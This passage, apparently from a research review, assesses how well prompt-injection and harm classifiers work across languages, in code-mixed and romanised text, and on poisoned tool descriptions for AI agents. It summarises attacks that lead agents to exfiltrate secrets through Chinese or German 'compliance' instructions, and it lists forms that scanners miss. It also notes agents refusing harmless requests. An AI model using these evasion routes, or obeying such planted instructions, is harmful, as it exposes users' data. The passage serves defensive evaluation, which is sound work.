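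Shan and Yang then trained their own classifier, SEALGuard, starting from SeaLLM, a language model for Southeast Asian languages. Without further training, SeaLLM flagged only 15% of the harmful prompts and jailbreaks it was given to classify. After training on 14,800 labelled prompts in the ten languages, it flagged 97%, and its precision implies that it flagged under 1% of harmless prompts. The base model evidently handled the languages well enough but needed labelled examples.

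The 97% figure probably overstates how well SEALGuard would detect new attacks. The training and test prompts came from the same collections and went through the same translation service. All the harmless prompts came from one dataset, Alpaca, and all the harmful ones came from others. SEALGuard may partly have learned to recognise each dataset's style, which would not help it detect harmful prompts from other sources.

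### Harm classifiers in African languages

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, tested harm classifiers and general language models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. They used xAI's language model Grok 3 to write scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, with two harmless and two harmful English prompts for each scenario. They translated the prompts with Google Translate, and native speakers reviewed the translations and corrected errors, including any change that made a harmful prompt harmless or the reverse.

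This is a more careful test than one that relies on machine translation alone. It also partly separates language from culture, because the English prompts have the same African settings as the translated ones. If a classifier does worse in Hausa than in English, unfamiliarity with Nigerian politics can't be the whole explanation. Three native speakers of each language labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe, and on average all three agreed on 98.8% of them.

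Azime and colleagues measured performance with weighted F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. They calculated F1 separately for safe and unsafe prompts, then averaged the two scores, weighted by the number of prompts of each type. The test has about as many safe prompts as unsafe ones, so random guessing would score about 50% and flagging everything about 33%.

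Nearly half of the dedicated harm classifiers scored 53.1% or less, which is at best barely better than guessing. Google's 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 53.1%, and the 27-billion-parameter version did worse. The larger of two general language models with extra training in African languages scored 90.6%, so it was possible to classify the prompts.

Some of the classifiers' poor performance may come from how Azime and colleagues used them. They gave the models five differently worded instructions of their own and averaged the results. A classifier such as Llama Guard normally works with its own fixed instructions and list of harm categories, and it may do worse without them. One of the five instructions was to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, which could have increased false positives.

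Llama Guard and WildGuard, another harm classifier, mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other dedicated classifiers tended to flag harmless ones. A team that measured only recall might conclude that the other classifiers worked well in African languages. Azime and colleagues reported both error rates but averaged them over the ten languages.

The models that did best at recognising harmful prompts often had the largest gaps between English and the African languages, since a model that is close to guessing in English can't get much worse. One model with extra training in African languages did slightly better in those languages than in English. But its English score was 41.8%, below random guessing, so this small advantage is no reason to use it as a detector.

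Prompted language models also sometimes failed to return a judgment or had the request blocked by their provider's safety filter, which a recall figure might not reveal. Azime and colleagues used three commercial models to judge other models' responses to the prompts, retrying each blocked request up to three times. For unsafe prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash still returned no judgment in 5% of English cases and 36% of African-language cases. The figures for Claude Fable 5 were 63% and 71%, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in about 0.1% of cases in both groups.

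An injection detector built on a general language model could have the same problem. A scanner that treats a missing answer as "safe" lets an attack through whenever the model fails to answer, while one that treats it as "unsafe" blocks harmless text along with attacks. Claude Fable 5 returned no judgment for 3% of safe English prompts and 11% of safe African-language ones, so blocking on missing answers could raise the false-positive rate. Anyone testing such a detector should count missing answers separately for each language.

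### Does the loss grow as a language gets rarer?

There is some evidence for the common claim that detectors do worse the less data a language has. Aziz and colleagues' models refused far fewer harmful prompts in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and AFRIGUARD's dedicated classifiers did poorly across ten languages with fairly little text. But a difference between two groups of languages doesn't show that the loss grows steadily as data gets scarcer, or that scarcity is the cause.

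The ten AFRIGUARD languages would be suitable for testing whether rarity determines the loss, because the amount of web text available in them varies widely. One large web corpus contains about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili, 509 of Amharic, 88 of Oromo and 5 of Wolof. If it does, a classifier's gap with English should be smallest in Swahili and largest in Wolof. Azime and colleagues emphasise averages, which can't show whether this is so.

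Azime and colleagues also tested a small multilingual classifier that labels whether a response is a refusal. On language models' responses to unsafe prompts, it found few refusals in most of the African languages, but sometimes found more in Amharic and Swahili, which are among the three languages with the most text. The language models may have refused more often in these two. However, a classifier that Azime and colleagues had trained on African languages found more refusals in the same responses, so the original classifier was probably missing many in the rarer languages.

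Other results fit the claim less well. Shan and Yang tested every classifier on the same prompts in the same nine languages, so the rarity of the languages can't explain why OpenAI's service lost three times as many points as the larger Llama Guard. In *GenTel-Safe*, Prompt Guard had its lowest prompt-leaking score in German and its highest in Japanese, although both languages have plenty of data.

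*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test by government institutes from several countries, provides indirect evidence about models' own safeguards. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable. The English baseline was reasonably strong, and results in the other languages were generally within 10 to 15% of it.

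The two models were weakest on a set of 251 prompts that contained injections and jailbreaks. At least one model gave an acceptable response only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean have far more text available than Kiswahili, so the amount of text alone does not predict where the safeguards will fail. As in Shan and Yang's test, the choice of model made a large difference within the same language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories of harm.

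Vij and colleagues also used a third language model to judge the responses. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. Injections and jailbreaks caused the most disagreements in every non-English language where they were tested, partly because the judge missed malicious intent. The judge's task is closer to that of a prompted detector, although it assessed responses and did not look for planted instructions. The order of the languages may also reflect differences in how strict the annotators were, since different institutes annotated different languages.

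Small samples make such rankings even less certain. With 251 prompts and a true rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. A test with 500 attacks per language, about the size of AFRIGUARD's, has a margin of about ±3.5 points when recall is 80%. It could detect a drop of 9 points if the attacks were the same in both languages and the translations were good.

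A language's rarity is therefore a reason to test a detector more carefully, but it doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy the detector will lose. Knowing whether the developer trained the detector on labelled examples in that language is probably more useful. Even then, a score for Swahili or Korean describes only the kind of text in the test. Vij and colleagues warn that English names left in a translated prompt turn it into mixed-language text, and real users often mix languages much more thoroughly.

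## What happens when languages are mixed or written in Latin letters?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well injection detectors work on code-mixed or romanised text. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of classifier and is mildly reassuring. When prompts mixed languages, two harm filters gave different results for many of them but flagged about the same share overall. Classifiers that use a model's internal signals to detect false answers also kept working on Hindi mixed with English. Both results have weaknesses, and neither involved planted instructions.

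### Identifying the language of mixed text

A detector can work without identifying a text's language, but some ways of improving detection require it. A team that sets a separate threshold for each language has to identify the language to choose the right one, and a pipeline that translates text before scanning has to identify which text to translate. Language identification tools usually give a whole passage a single label, so a Hindi sentence with English nouns might be labelled either Hindi or English.

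Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, tested language identification tools on real mixed-language sentences in ten language pairs, counting each tool's two most probable languages as its answer. Most tools almost never got both languages right. The best result was 16%, for Basque mixed with Spanish, and the reported results for English mixed with Hindi were all below 0.5%. The tools named one of the two languages in about half the sentences, so they must often have named neither. Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, had already concluded that no existing approach was adequate.

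Labelling each word separately works much better. In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 123 million single-language examples and then on about 634,000 mixed ones. After the first stage, the model identified single-language text almost perfectly but labelled only 54% of words correctly in a test of 11 language pairs. After the second stage, it reached 93%, while three older tools scored 34% to 72%. Some of the mixed training data came from the same corpus as this test, but accuracy also rose from 77% to 95% on a second test. Neither test included a pair with an Indian or African language.

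Injection detectors may have the same problem. A multilingual detector could have been trained on thousands of attacks in English and thousands in Hindi, but none that switch between the two mid-sentence. However, an English-trained detector may recognise the English words in a mixed text, so mixed text isn't necessarily harder for it than pure Hindi.

Mixed-language text may well be normal in tool descriptions. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore's AI safety institute noted that software developers commonly mix Hindi and English, and it left tool and variable names in English when it translated agent tests into Hindi.

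### Romanised text and its spelling

*The Invisible Gap* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people use digital services through romanised text, yet the common multilingual benchmarks it reviews contain no romanised text. Most Indian languages have no standard spelling in Latin letters. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives four attested spellings of one word that means "complete" in both Hindi and Urdu: sampoorn, samporan, sampuran and sumpoorn. A pattern detector would need an entry for every spelling, and a classifier may split each spelling into different tokens.

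Romanisation also removes script as a clue to which language a text is in. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts but very similar in Latin letters. On a benchmark of Indian languages, the best earlier tools identified the language with nearly 99% accuracy in native script but just over 80% in romanised text. Benton and colleagues raised the best F1 score from 74.7% to 88.2% by training on artificially romanised text with varied spellings.

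Romanised text can also take up more of a detector's token limit than native script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its tokeniser, designed for Indian languages, needed 1.84 times as many tokens for romanised text as for native script, averaged over eight languages. Tamil needed 5.96 tokens per word in Latin letters and 2.31 in Tamil script, so a 512-token window would hold about 86 words in Latin letters, compared with about 220 in Tamil script. The romanised text was produced with a fixed transliteration scheme, and natural spelling could give different figures. A tokeniser built mainly for English might even need fewer tokens for romanised text than for native script.

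General language models also do worse on such text, which matters for detectors that prompt one to act as a judge. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested 19 models on romanised instructions that mixed Indian languages with English, and nearly all were less accurate than they were in plain English. Of the seven tasks, toxicity detection was one of the two with the lowest accuracy.

The evidence conflicts on whether models would follow romanised instructions that a detector missed. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave 12 models harmless tasks wrapped in adversarial instructions in 12 South Asian languages. The attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time in native script, 41.6% in romanised text and 48.8% when native and romanised lines alternated. In *Minionese*, by contrast, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that romanising harmful requests made three smaller models much more likely to comply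 in several languages.

The scoring may explain part of the difference. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri required answers in a fixed format and counted malformed ones as abstentions, so a model that didn't understand the text could look safe. It would therefore be unwise to assume that romanised instructions are harmless because models can't read them.

### Two harm filters tested on code-mixed prompts

The most direct comparison of mixed and English text comes from image generation. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, where 524 participants wrote prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. Participants could use any language they preferred, so the mixing is natural, unlike in most tests.

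Rastogi and colleagues used Google Translate to turn the non-English parts of the code-mixed prompts into English. They then ran both versions through Google's ShieldGemma and the Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity.

| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Flagged only the English version | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only the mixed version | 1.57% | 4.97% |
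| Flagged both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English, but 39% of those flagged prompts passed when code-mixed. That share was about 25% for the Perspective API. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-mixed prompts can get past filters that would stop the English versions. That is true for individual prompts, but nearly as many passed in English and were flagged when code-mixed. ShieldGemma flagged 4.90% of the code-mixed versions, about half a percentage point less than in English, and the Perspective API's rate fell from 20.9% to 20.6%.

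Differences this small could be due to chance. About 20% of the roughly 20,500 unique prompts mixed languages within a sentence, which suggests the test used around 4,100 prompts. In that case, ShieldGemma would have stopped flagging about 87 prompts when they were mixed and started flagging 64 others. If mixing made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. A gap at least as large as the Perspective API's would occur more than half the time.

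Many of the changes may come from prompts that already scored close to the threshold, where replacing a single word can be enough to change the result. In one example, a prompt about a man holding a rope was harmless in English but was flagged when "rope" was replaced with the Hausa word. A comparison with reworded English prompts would show how often results change when the language stays the same, but Rastogi and colleagues do not report one.

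The filters also caught little to begin with. Every prompt produced at least one image that a participant considered harmful, yet ShieldGemma passed 93% of them in both versions. Not all of these were mistakes, because the organisers encouraged participants to write prompts that looked harmless as text. The text alone was not labelled, so the results can't show either filter's recall.

The labels for mixed prompts may also be unreliable. Rastogi and colleagues used an automatic tool to identify languages, and the ones it reported most often included some that people in these regions are unlikely to speak, such as Greek and Russian. Some "mixed" prompts may have been English with a few local names, which would make the effect of mixing look smaller than it is.

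The test is most useful for injection detection as a template for a better one. A team could compare mixed-language attacks with their English versions in the same way, but it should also include harmless texts and count changes in both directions.

### Detectors that read a model's internal signals

A different kind of detector uses the numbers a language model computes while reading a text, called its hidden states. A classifier trained on English hidden states might carry over to mixed text, much as one built on a multilingual encoder might carry over to Hindi. The usual classifier is a linear probe:

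$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at one layer and one token, $w$ and $b$ are values learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested this for hallucinations, meaning answers that the source text doesn't support. The test used 2,242 Hindi and 1,190 English questions, each with a passage containing the answer. Singh made mixed versions of the Hindi items by keeping the Hindi grammar and aiming to replace 40% of the content words with English ones from a dictionary. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Singh then trained probes on the models' hidden states at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the answer. The table gives the AUROC for each probe.

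| Model and token | English probe on English | English probe on mixed text | Hindi probe on mixed text | Mixed-text probe on mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompt | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1, answer | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, prompt | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, answer | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, prompt | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
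| Qwen2.5, answer | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Probes trained without mixed text scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on it. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, they either beat a probe trained on mixed text or scored less than 0.05 below it. Hindi probes always did better than English ones, which Singh attributes to the Hindi grammar and script that remained in the mixed versions.

These results look almost too good, because the English probes did better on mixed text than on English in every row. This suggests that the labels for mixed text were easier to predict. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. By this measure, Mistral answered 60.9% of the English questions correctly but under 1% of the Hindi and mixed ones, even though the answers were in the passages. The method may have marked many correct answers wrong because they used different words or a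 different language from the reference. A probe could then score well by recognising the form of an answer rather than whether it was true.

The small number of correct answers also makes the figures less precise. Mistral gave at most 22 correct answers on mixed text, so an AUROC of 0.96 would have a margin of error of about ±0.06. The earlier finding that hallucination classifiers trained on English labels lost 29% of their AUROC in Hindi is another reason for caution.

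Singh notes that his mixed text also lacks the natural switching points and varied transliteration found in what people write. The Hindi words kept their own script, so the experiment didn't cover fully romanised text. Ifebi and colleagues suspect that the internal signal of harm collapses in such text, but the probe results they present are for fully translated prompts and don't test this directly.

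There is more direct evidence that probes can detect injections across languages, but it covers only fully translated text. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect from an agent's hidden states whether it has encountered a planted instruction. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with injections, a probe trained on English had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in a Chinese translation. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the layer that transferred best on the test data. The agent's model, Qwen3-8B, also comes from a Chinese company and probably handles Chinese much better than Amharic or romanised Hindi.

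Together, these studies make probes promising for mixed text, but they don't show that a probe would detect injections in it. A hallucination probe checks whether an answer agrees with a passage, while an injection probe has to detect that an instruction is in the wrong place. An attacker can also revise an injection until it gets past a detector, whereas nobody wrote Singh's questions to mislead his probes. A probe also needs access to hidden states, which commercial model services normally don't provide, so a metadata scanner would have to run its own open model.

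### Testing injection detectors on such text

*MIPIAD* (2026), the closest study of an injection detector, presents mixed-language input as a practical problem, but its evaluation covers English and machine-translated Bangla. There seem to be no available recall or false-positive rates for code-mixed or romanised text, so a team that expects such text has to measure them itself.

Software can romanise an existing test set in minutes, but scores on that text may be misleading. An earlier language identification system, tested on the benchmark that Benton and colleagues used, scored 96.0% on text romanised by the same software as its training data and 80.4% on text romanised by people. An injection detector trained on software-romanised attacks could show a similar gap. The test texts should therefore come from several people who normally write the language in Latin letters, each using their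 own spelling.

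## Do the same drops occur for instructions planted in tool metadata?

They probably do, but no available study tests this directly. The closest evidence comes from Shaikh and Montaruli, whose attacks on AI agents succeeded 66.0% of the time when the poisoned tool description contained Chinese or German text, compared with 29.2% for a wider group of poisoned descriptions. Their pattern scanner also missed non-English instructions. But they did not report how well the same attacks worked in English or test a trained classifier.

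### Attacks with Chinese and German text

Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, each in 11 agent frameworks and directly through OpenAI's API. In each run, the agent had access to one server with five legitimate tools for handling files and making web requests, and another server whose tools had poisoned metadata. The user asked for something harmless, while the attack was usually designed to make the agent send a secret from a planted file to the attacker's address.

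An attempt counted as a success if the agent read the planted file, put the secret or the attacker's address into a tool call, or contacted that address. Under this broad definition, about half of the successes were calls to dummy tools that sent nothing, and the secret verifiably reached the attacker in only 12.1% of all successes. But the definition was the same for every scenario, and a second full run changed the overall success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the figures are good enough for comparing types of attack.

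The 66.0% comes from "language-switch" scenarios, which used Chinese or German text to present sending the data as a compliance requirement. The 29.2% is for poisoned descriptions in general and excludes AG2, a framework that rarely carried out the calls requested in the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that models' safety training is weaker in other languages than in English.

The true gap may be even wider, because the general group probably includes the language-switch scenarios, which have no separate entry in the results by type of attack. The paper gives the number of scenarios of each type only in its supplementary material. If there were two language-switch scenarios, one in each language, the other 24 scenarios in the group would have succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

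Having so few scenarios would also make the result less reliable. Two scenarios would give about 410 attempts across all the models and frameworks, but only two different attacks. If one were unusually persuasive, trying it on more models would not reveal that.

These scenarios differed from the others in claiming authority as well as in language. Shaikh and Montaruli observe that their most successful scenarios gave the agent a reason to obey, and one of the successful English types also described the data transfer as a matter of compliance. Claims of authority don't always work, though, since scenarios that imitated official protocol markers succeeded only 3.3% of the time. Without an English version of the same text, we can't tell how much of the 66.0% comes from the language and how much from the wording.

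The weakness can't be equally serious in every model either. Across all 45 scenarios, only 20 of 1,522 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5). If two of the scenarios used a language switch, at most about a third of the language-switch attempts could have worked on these three models, and the other 15 models must have complied at least 70% of the time to bring the overall rate to 66.0%.

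There is also plenty of training data in German and Chinese, so all 18 models can probably read both. Some may not understand Amharic well enough to follow an instruction in it, so the 66.0% is a poor guide to low-resource languages.

### What the pattern scanner missed

The scanner read the 95 tool descriptions in the 45 scenarios and rejected a scenario if it flagged any of them. It rejected 20 scenarios (44%), while it flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions from ten public servers. The check for command verbs caught all 20, and the length check caught no others. The check for encoded content found nothing because the scenarios used an encoding it didn't look for.

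Shaikh and Montaruli list several forms that the scanner missed, including text in another language, instructions phrased as policy statements, instructions built around a file path, and text in invisible characters. In some scenarios, the instruction was in a tool's result, which a metadata scanner never reads.

The language-switch attacks presented the data transfer as a compliance requirement, which is much like a policy statement. An English version might therefore have got past the scanner too.

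Without separate recall figures for each language, the size of any drop is unknown. Even a drop to zero would be weak evidence of how trained classifiers would perform, because a multilingual encoder might recognise attacks that a list of English verbs can't match.

### Trained scanners and English data

*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers for tool descriptions, but only in English. The researchers took 485 malicious descriptions from *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tool-poisoning attacks. They collected harmless descriptions from public code repositories, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian, and read them to check that they were in English and contained no attacks.

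They then trained three kinds of classifier. One used BERT, an encoder pretrained on English. Another was a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text in both directions. The third was a support vector classifier, which represents each text by how often it uses particular words. All three correctly labelled all 142 descriptions held back for testing, 48 of them malicious. By comparison, the patterns from Cisco's MCP Scanner caught 10 of the 48 attacks and flagged 6 of the 94 harmless descriptions.

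A classifier with a true recall of about 94% could still get a perfect score on 48 attacks. A bigger concern is that, as with SEALGuard, the attacks and the harmless descriptions came from different sources, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise style. Even the support vector classifier, which largely ignores word order, made no mistakes, so the test was probably easy.

The BERT classifier might fail in another language because the words that influenced it most were English. "Must", "should" and "will" pushed it towards "malicious", while "get", "list" and "details" pushed it towards "harmless". A description written in Chinese contains none of these words, and an encoder pretrained on English has had little chance to learn their Chinese equivalents. The support vector classifier would probably do even worse. If it counts whole words, as such classifiers usually do, it gives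 the same label to every description that contains no words from its training data.

Mattsson and colleagues machine-translated their English descriptions into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and then back into English. The reworded English versions expanded their training set from about 1,000 descriptions to nearly 4,000. The intermediate translations could have served as a rough first test in four more languages, but the team did not understand languages such as Mandarin and could not have checked the content. They name Mandarin as a gap because many MCP tools have Mandarin descriptions.

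MCPTox's published success rates can't show whether language matters, because they aren't broken down by language. Wang and colleagues based the benchmark on 353 real tools from 45 servers and used language models to write the poisoned descriptions, which they then checked by hand. They don't state which languages the descriptions are in. The examples they print are in English, although one of the two directories from which they chose servers was Chinese.

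Where a scanner runs can matter as much as its training data. The scanner built by Mattsson and colleagues checks a tool after the model has chosen it, just before the call. In MCPTox, the model calls a trusted tool and the poisoned one never runs, so such a scanner would check only the trusted tool's harmless description and let the call through, whatever the language of the attack. Scanning all descriptions when the client fetches them avoids this problem.

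### Why results from ordinary text may not carry over

In earlier tests, some detectors lost a few percentage points outside English and others lost half their recall. The drops for metadata could be larger or smaller, partly because metadata often contains English even when its author writes in another language.

Singapore's Hindi translations, which kept tool and variable names in English, were part of a joint test by government institutes. The institutes translated 132 tools into each of eight languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). They left keywords unchanged and translated names only where programmers normally would or where it helped to expose possible failures.

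The English left in such descriptions might help a detector trained on English, as it might in other mixed-language text. But harmless descriptions contain the same kinds of words, so the detector might also raise more false alarms.

Tool descriptions are also short. Only 3 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 125 harmless descriptions exceeded 500 characters. Even in a language that needs four times as many tokens as English, most would probably fit within a classifier's 512-token limit. Truncation should therefore cause fewer misses than it does with long documents, though a short text also gives the classifier less evidence.

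The attacks may also be different. Wang and colleagues took attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that puts injections in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. They tested them on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Attack in the tool description | Success with reasoning | Success without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written for tool descriptions | 41.8% | 14.0% |
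| Moved from tool results | 0.1% | 0.0% |

They suggest that an instruction in a tool result stands out because it is the latest thing the agent has read. A tool description is one of many the agent reads before starting the task. According to Wang and colleagues, an effective poisoned description has to say when the instruction applies, give a plausible reason for it, and specify the harmful action. The attacks from InjecAgent contained only the action.

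Wang and colleagues also found that adding stock phrases typical of prompt injections raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. A detector trained on chat attacks may rely heavily on such phrases, but an attacker who poisons a tool description hardly needs them. The detector could therefore have similar recall on ordinary injections in English and German and still miss poisoned descriptions in both languages.

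However, ordinary injections can succeed in tool descriptions. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed the same attack text in either a tool's result or its description and tested 13 models on AgentDojo's agent tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time in results and 31.5% in descriptions. The near-zero rates on Qwen3-8B may therefore reflect the particular attacks or the model rather than a general weakness of injections in metadata.

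The models behind these averages also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 8.8% of the attacks in tool results and 74.6% of those in descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the safer model in one location was the less safe one in the other. Sakib and colleagues did not vary the language, but their results are a good reason not to choose an agent for non-English tools based on how well it resists injections in tool results.

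### A missed attack also needs a compliant agent

Low recall in a language is dangerous only if the agent obeys the attacks that the scanner misses. If $R$ is the scanner's recall and $C$ is the share of missed attacks that the agent obeys, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds})=(1-R)\times C$$

The invented values below show why recall alone can be misleading.

| Language of the description | Recall | Compliance | Attacks that succeed |
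|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| A language the agent reads well | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| A language the agent barely understands | 30% | 5% | 3.5% |

The scanner has its lowest recall in the third language, but the fewest attacks succeed there. With the same scanner, the share of successful attacks there would rise from 3.5% to 28% if a new model complied 40% of the time in that language as well.

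Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner missed instructions written in invisible characters, but none of the 209 attempts with such instructions succeeded. It also missed Chinese and German text, which was much more dangerous because the agents often obeyed it.

A team can't always multiply overall recall by the compliance rate, because the attacks that a scanner misses may not be typical. Suppose recall is 50% and the agent would obey 40% of all the attacks. If the scanner catches every attack that the agent would obey, none succeed, but if it misses all of those, 40% of all the attacks succeed. The team therefore needs to test the scanner and the agent on the same descriptions.

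The joint test offers some evidence about compliance. The institutes ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. In 38 of these tasks, a tool returned text containing an injection. The Farsi evaluators reported that both models frequently failed to execute translated tools and only partly completed many tasks. An agent that can't use a tool can't carry out an attack that depends on it, so compliance may be lower in languages where agents often fail to use tools.

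There are several reasons not to rely on this. Some failures came from the translations, for example when a name had changed in the task but not in the matching tool. The agents also failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. And an attacker doesn't have to translate a whole tool, because a Farsi instruction in one description could make the agent use a trusted tool that still has its English name.

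The agents also seemed to handle mixed text fairly well. The Hindi evaluators reported that several tools worked with a mixture of Hindi and English. Tools that needed an exact match failed more easily, and one task failed because an agent had translated Hindi names into English.

Seah and colleagues' results show no sign that agents were generally less safe outside English on tasks with injections. Averaged over the two models, they passed 37% of these tasks in English, about 36% in Hindi and Japanese, and 55% in Swahili. One model passed 84% of the privacy-related injection tasks in English and 92% in French, a difference of only two tasks.

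These pass rates only roughly measure how often agents obeyed the injections. An agent also failed if it refused the user's harmless request, so not every failure means it obeyed the injection. Sometimes an agent passed because it treated the injection as ordinary text to copy. Different institutes judged different languages. All the injections were in tool results, so the figures could be quite different for tool metadata.

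Simple changes to the agent's prompt may not do much to reduce compliance with instructions in tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues repeated the user's request to remind the agent of its real task. On banking tasks with three models, this lowered the success rate of attacks in tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but attacks in descriptions succeeded 51.1% of the time without the reminder and 54.6% with it. Marking untrusted text with special delimiters did not help with descriptions either. Filtering out tools based on their descriptions stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

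### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether language explains the 66.0% success rate, researchers would need to test each attack in English and German, with and without the claim of authority. Shaikh and Montaruli's inference would be supported if the German versions succeeded more often both with and without the claim. If the claim raised success just as much in English and the language made little difference, the claim would be the better explanation.

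Testing scanners requires a larger set of descriptions. Researchers could build one by copying the descriptions of real tools and planting an instruction in each copy. The harmless and poisoned versions would come from the same source, so a classifier could not tell them apart by dataset style. The attacks should be new, because some scanners have already been trained on MCPTox.

The translations should cover languages with very different amounts of data, such as German, Hindi, Swahili and Amharic. Native speakers would check whether each planted instruction kept its meaning and whether the tool names still matched. They would also check that the harmless descriptions read as if a developer had written them, with English terms where developers normally use them.

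The scanners should include several trained classifiers. Both versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2 would be useful because only the larger one has a multilingual encoder. Protect AI's classifier and the BERT classifier from Mattsson and colleagues would show how scanners trained on English perform. A prompted language model and a pattern scanner would cover the other two types of scanner.

Researchers should set each scanner's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate on harmless English descriptions and report recall and false positives for every language. They should then repeat the test with a separate threshold for each language, set at a 1% false-positive rate in that language, to see whether this alone restores recall.

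Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate requires many more harmless descriptions than the 125 that Shaikh and Montaruli used, since 1% of 125 is only about one description. With 1,000 harmless descriptions and 10 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

A result from the joint test shows why harmless texts are essential. The Farsi evaluators found that Granite Guardian, a harm classifier, flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information, and they suggested using it as an extra safeguard. But in 50 of the 79 sensitive-information tasks, the user's request was benign in intent, although some requests were risky or unclear. The classifier must have flagged nearly all of those 50, so its high recall may come from flagging almost everything.

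Each attack would exist in English and in another language, so researchers could compare the results pair by pair. An invented example with 100 attacks shows how.

| | Flagged in Swahili | Missed in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in English | 70 | 15 |
| Missed in English | 5 | 10 |

Recall is 85% in English and 75% in Swahili. McNemar's test ignores the 80 attacks with the same result in both languages and asks whether the other 20 are split more unevenly than chance would explain. If $b$ is the number flagged only in English and $c$ is the number flagged only in Swahili, the test statistic is

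$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(15-5)^2}{15+5}=5$$

If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A test that treated the English and Swahili attacks as two unrelated samples would give about 8%, so pairing makes it easier to detect a real drop with the same number of translations.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so the attacks should not all be small variations on a few templates. Researchers would also have to correct for the number of comparisons. Five scanners and eight languages would require 40 tests, and about two would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if language never mattered.

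Researchers should then give the same descriptions to several agents in an isolated environment with fake secrets, to measure how often the agents obey the attacks that each scanner misses. They should also run the tasks without any planted instructions, which Shaikh and Montaruli did not do. Suppose an agent completes 90% of ordinary tasks with German tools but only 30% with Amharic ones. A low attack success rate in Amharic would then probably reflect the agent's limited ability, and it could rise if a developer switched to a more capable model.

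## Do guards that judge an agent's tool calls depend on language?

Small guards often depend on language, while the strongest ones barely change. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the users' requests and left the rest of the guards' input unchanged. One guard with 9 billion parameters had a detection rate for unsafe tool calls 7.4 percentage points lower with requests in Amharic than in English. Error rates for leading commercial models changed by about one percentage point at most. Because the planted instructions were not translated, these results are only indirect evidence about attacks in other languages.

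### What an agent guard reads

An agent guard reads the user's request, the agent's steps so far and the proposed tool call before deciding whether to block that call, whereas a metadata scanner reads only the tool's description.

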